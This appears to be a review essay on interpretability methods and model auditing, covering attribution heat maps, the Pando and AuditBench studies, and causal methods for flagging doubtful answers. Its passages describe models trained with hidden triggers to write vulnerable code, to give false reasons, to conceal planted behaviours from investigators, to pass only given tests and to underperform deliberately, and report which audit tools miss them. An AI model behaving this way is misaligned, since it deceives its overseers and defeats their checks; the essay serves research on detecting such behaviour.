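Zednik's heat map of the clouds would have exposed the faulty tank detector because anyone can recognise clouds. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts. They found that explanations, including input attribution, were ineffective if the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Input attribution could also point to artefacts that a model did not rely on. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may work even for unknown cues, and notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanations.

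Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a test of this kind with language models. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of the ten facts in the input. For example, a rule about violating a safety policy might depend on whether oversight is low, whether logging is off and whether the risk is above 70. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The auditor was a pair of language models, so the test does not show how well people would do.

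A tool can appear useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to give the true reason for a decision, some to give a false reason based on other facts, and some to give no reason. They prove that, for the best possible auditor, a tool's benefit is limited:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I)

Here I is the information about a new decision that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already has, including the model's explanation. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, accuracy can rise by at most ten percentage points. If the auditor already has the model's whole rule, I is zero.

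The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of about two points. RelP is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. Both RelP and the gradient method score each fact by its influence on the decision.

| What the auditor had | No reason given | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
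| Also gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave its true reasons, reading them helped the most. Otherwise, input attribution helped, but the two methods for explaining the model's internals did not, partly because sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance at distinguishing the facts in the rule from the other facts.

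These conditions favoured token scores. Every rule used facts stated in the input, so there was no unstated step like "Texas" to discover. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders also came from a public collection for the original Gemma, and may have lacked features for the newly trained rules. Without any tool, a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions reached 78.5% when the stated reasons were false, almost the same as RelP, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules.

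The scores helped the auditor identify which facts a rule used more than they helped it work out the rule itself. For rules with four facts, RelP raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right facts from 34% to 57%. F1 penalises both missed facts and wrongly included ones. The auditor's accuracy at predicting decisions rose only from 57% to 61%, because it still had to work out the thresholds and how the facts combined.

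### Unfamiliar inputs

Running a model on a new input shows its answer but not whether the answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the model's usual steps helps predict whether it is right. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item costs between two given prices. The proposed steps are to check the price against each limit and then combine the results. To find the part of the activations that carries the results of these checks, a program swaps candidate parts between runs and compares the outputs with what the proposed steps would produce.

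They then change something irrelevant to the task, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They run the model on the unfamiliar question, take the part that should carry the checks, and insert it into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. The score for the new answer is

score = average of P(new answer | checks from the new question, everything else from a familiar one)

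A high score means the checks are enough to produce the new answer regardless of the other activations, so the model probably used its normal method. A low score suggests the model reached the answer in some other way and that the answer is less trustworthy.

Huang and colleagues compared methods based on causal features with the model's confidence and with classifiers trained on activations whose causal role nobody had established. They used the AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, Huang and colleagues' best method improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

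This is some of the better evidence that knowing a network's internal steps is useful in practice. The proposed steps don't have to be the only possible description of the network, as long as the scores identify wrong answers. But Huang and colleagues did not include token scores in the comparison. A heat map would probably help little in the price task, since all three prices could score highly whether or not the model had compared them correctly. The method also needs the model's activations on the new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer only after someone asks the question.

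### Hidden behaviour

Token scores explain an output someone already has, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour must first find a prompt that brings it out. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. A heat map might highlight "2024", but only after someone had tried that year and noticed the bad code. Simple classifiers trained on the activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active (AUC above 0.99), although detecting it did not remove the behaviour.

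*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety, and was further trained not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), questioned each version and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

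| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced beginnings of answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text. Whether access to the model's internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

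In one of the easier cases, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. The investigator succeeded in 15 by forcing the beginnings of the model's answers, which required no access to its internals.

The internal tools may have found useful evidence despite the low success rates. One model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence. Their tools did not include input attribution, so they compared internal tools with questioning and not with token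 scores.

Questioning a model works best when its written reasoning shows what it is doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical questions. The success of audits without access to a model's internals correlated at 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning explicitly used the bias. This fits Zhong and colleagues' result that stated reasons were the best tool as long as they were true.

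Sheshadri and colleagues also mention two earlier auditing games with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Games with so few teams can't establish which tools help people most, and researchers can't repeat a game with people who already know the answer.

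### Who has access to the model

Many users cannot choose freely between these explanations because they have no access to the weights.

| Access | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Text only | Rerunning the model with text removed, networks trained on its responses, the model's own statements |
| Text and output probabilities | Also precise leave-one-out scores, LIME, Shapley values and scores for an agent's steps |
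| Weights and activations | Also gradients, relevance propagation, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs |

Molnar notes that GPT-5 and Claude do not provide log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini provide them only for the most likely tokens. Users can still compute Shapley values from whether the model's top choice changes. These scores are rough, because a word that lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 appears to have no effect when the answer is still the most likely one.

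Some token scores require access to the model's weights, just as sparse autoencoders do. These include RelP and gradient scores, which did best in Zhong and colleagues' test when the model gave no reason or a false one. Barez and colleagues point out that people who use a deployed model often cannot see or change its activations. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, while the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku came from the company that owns it. With a closed model, a rejected loan applicant could at most change the application and run it again, if the lender allowed it. A regulator would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model's internal steps.
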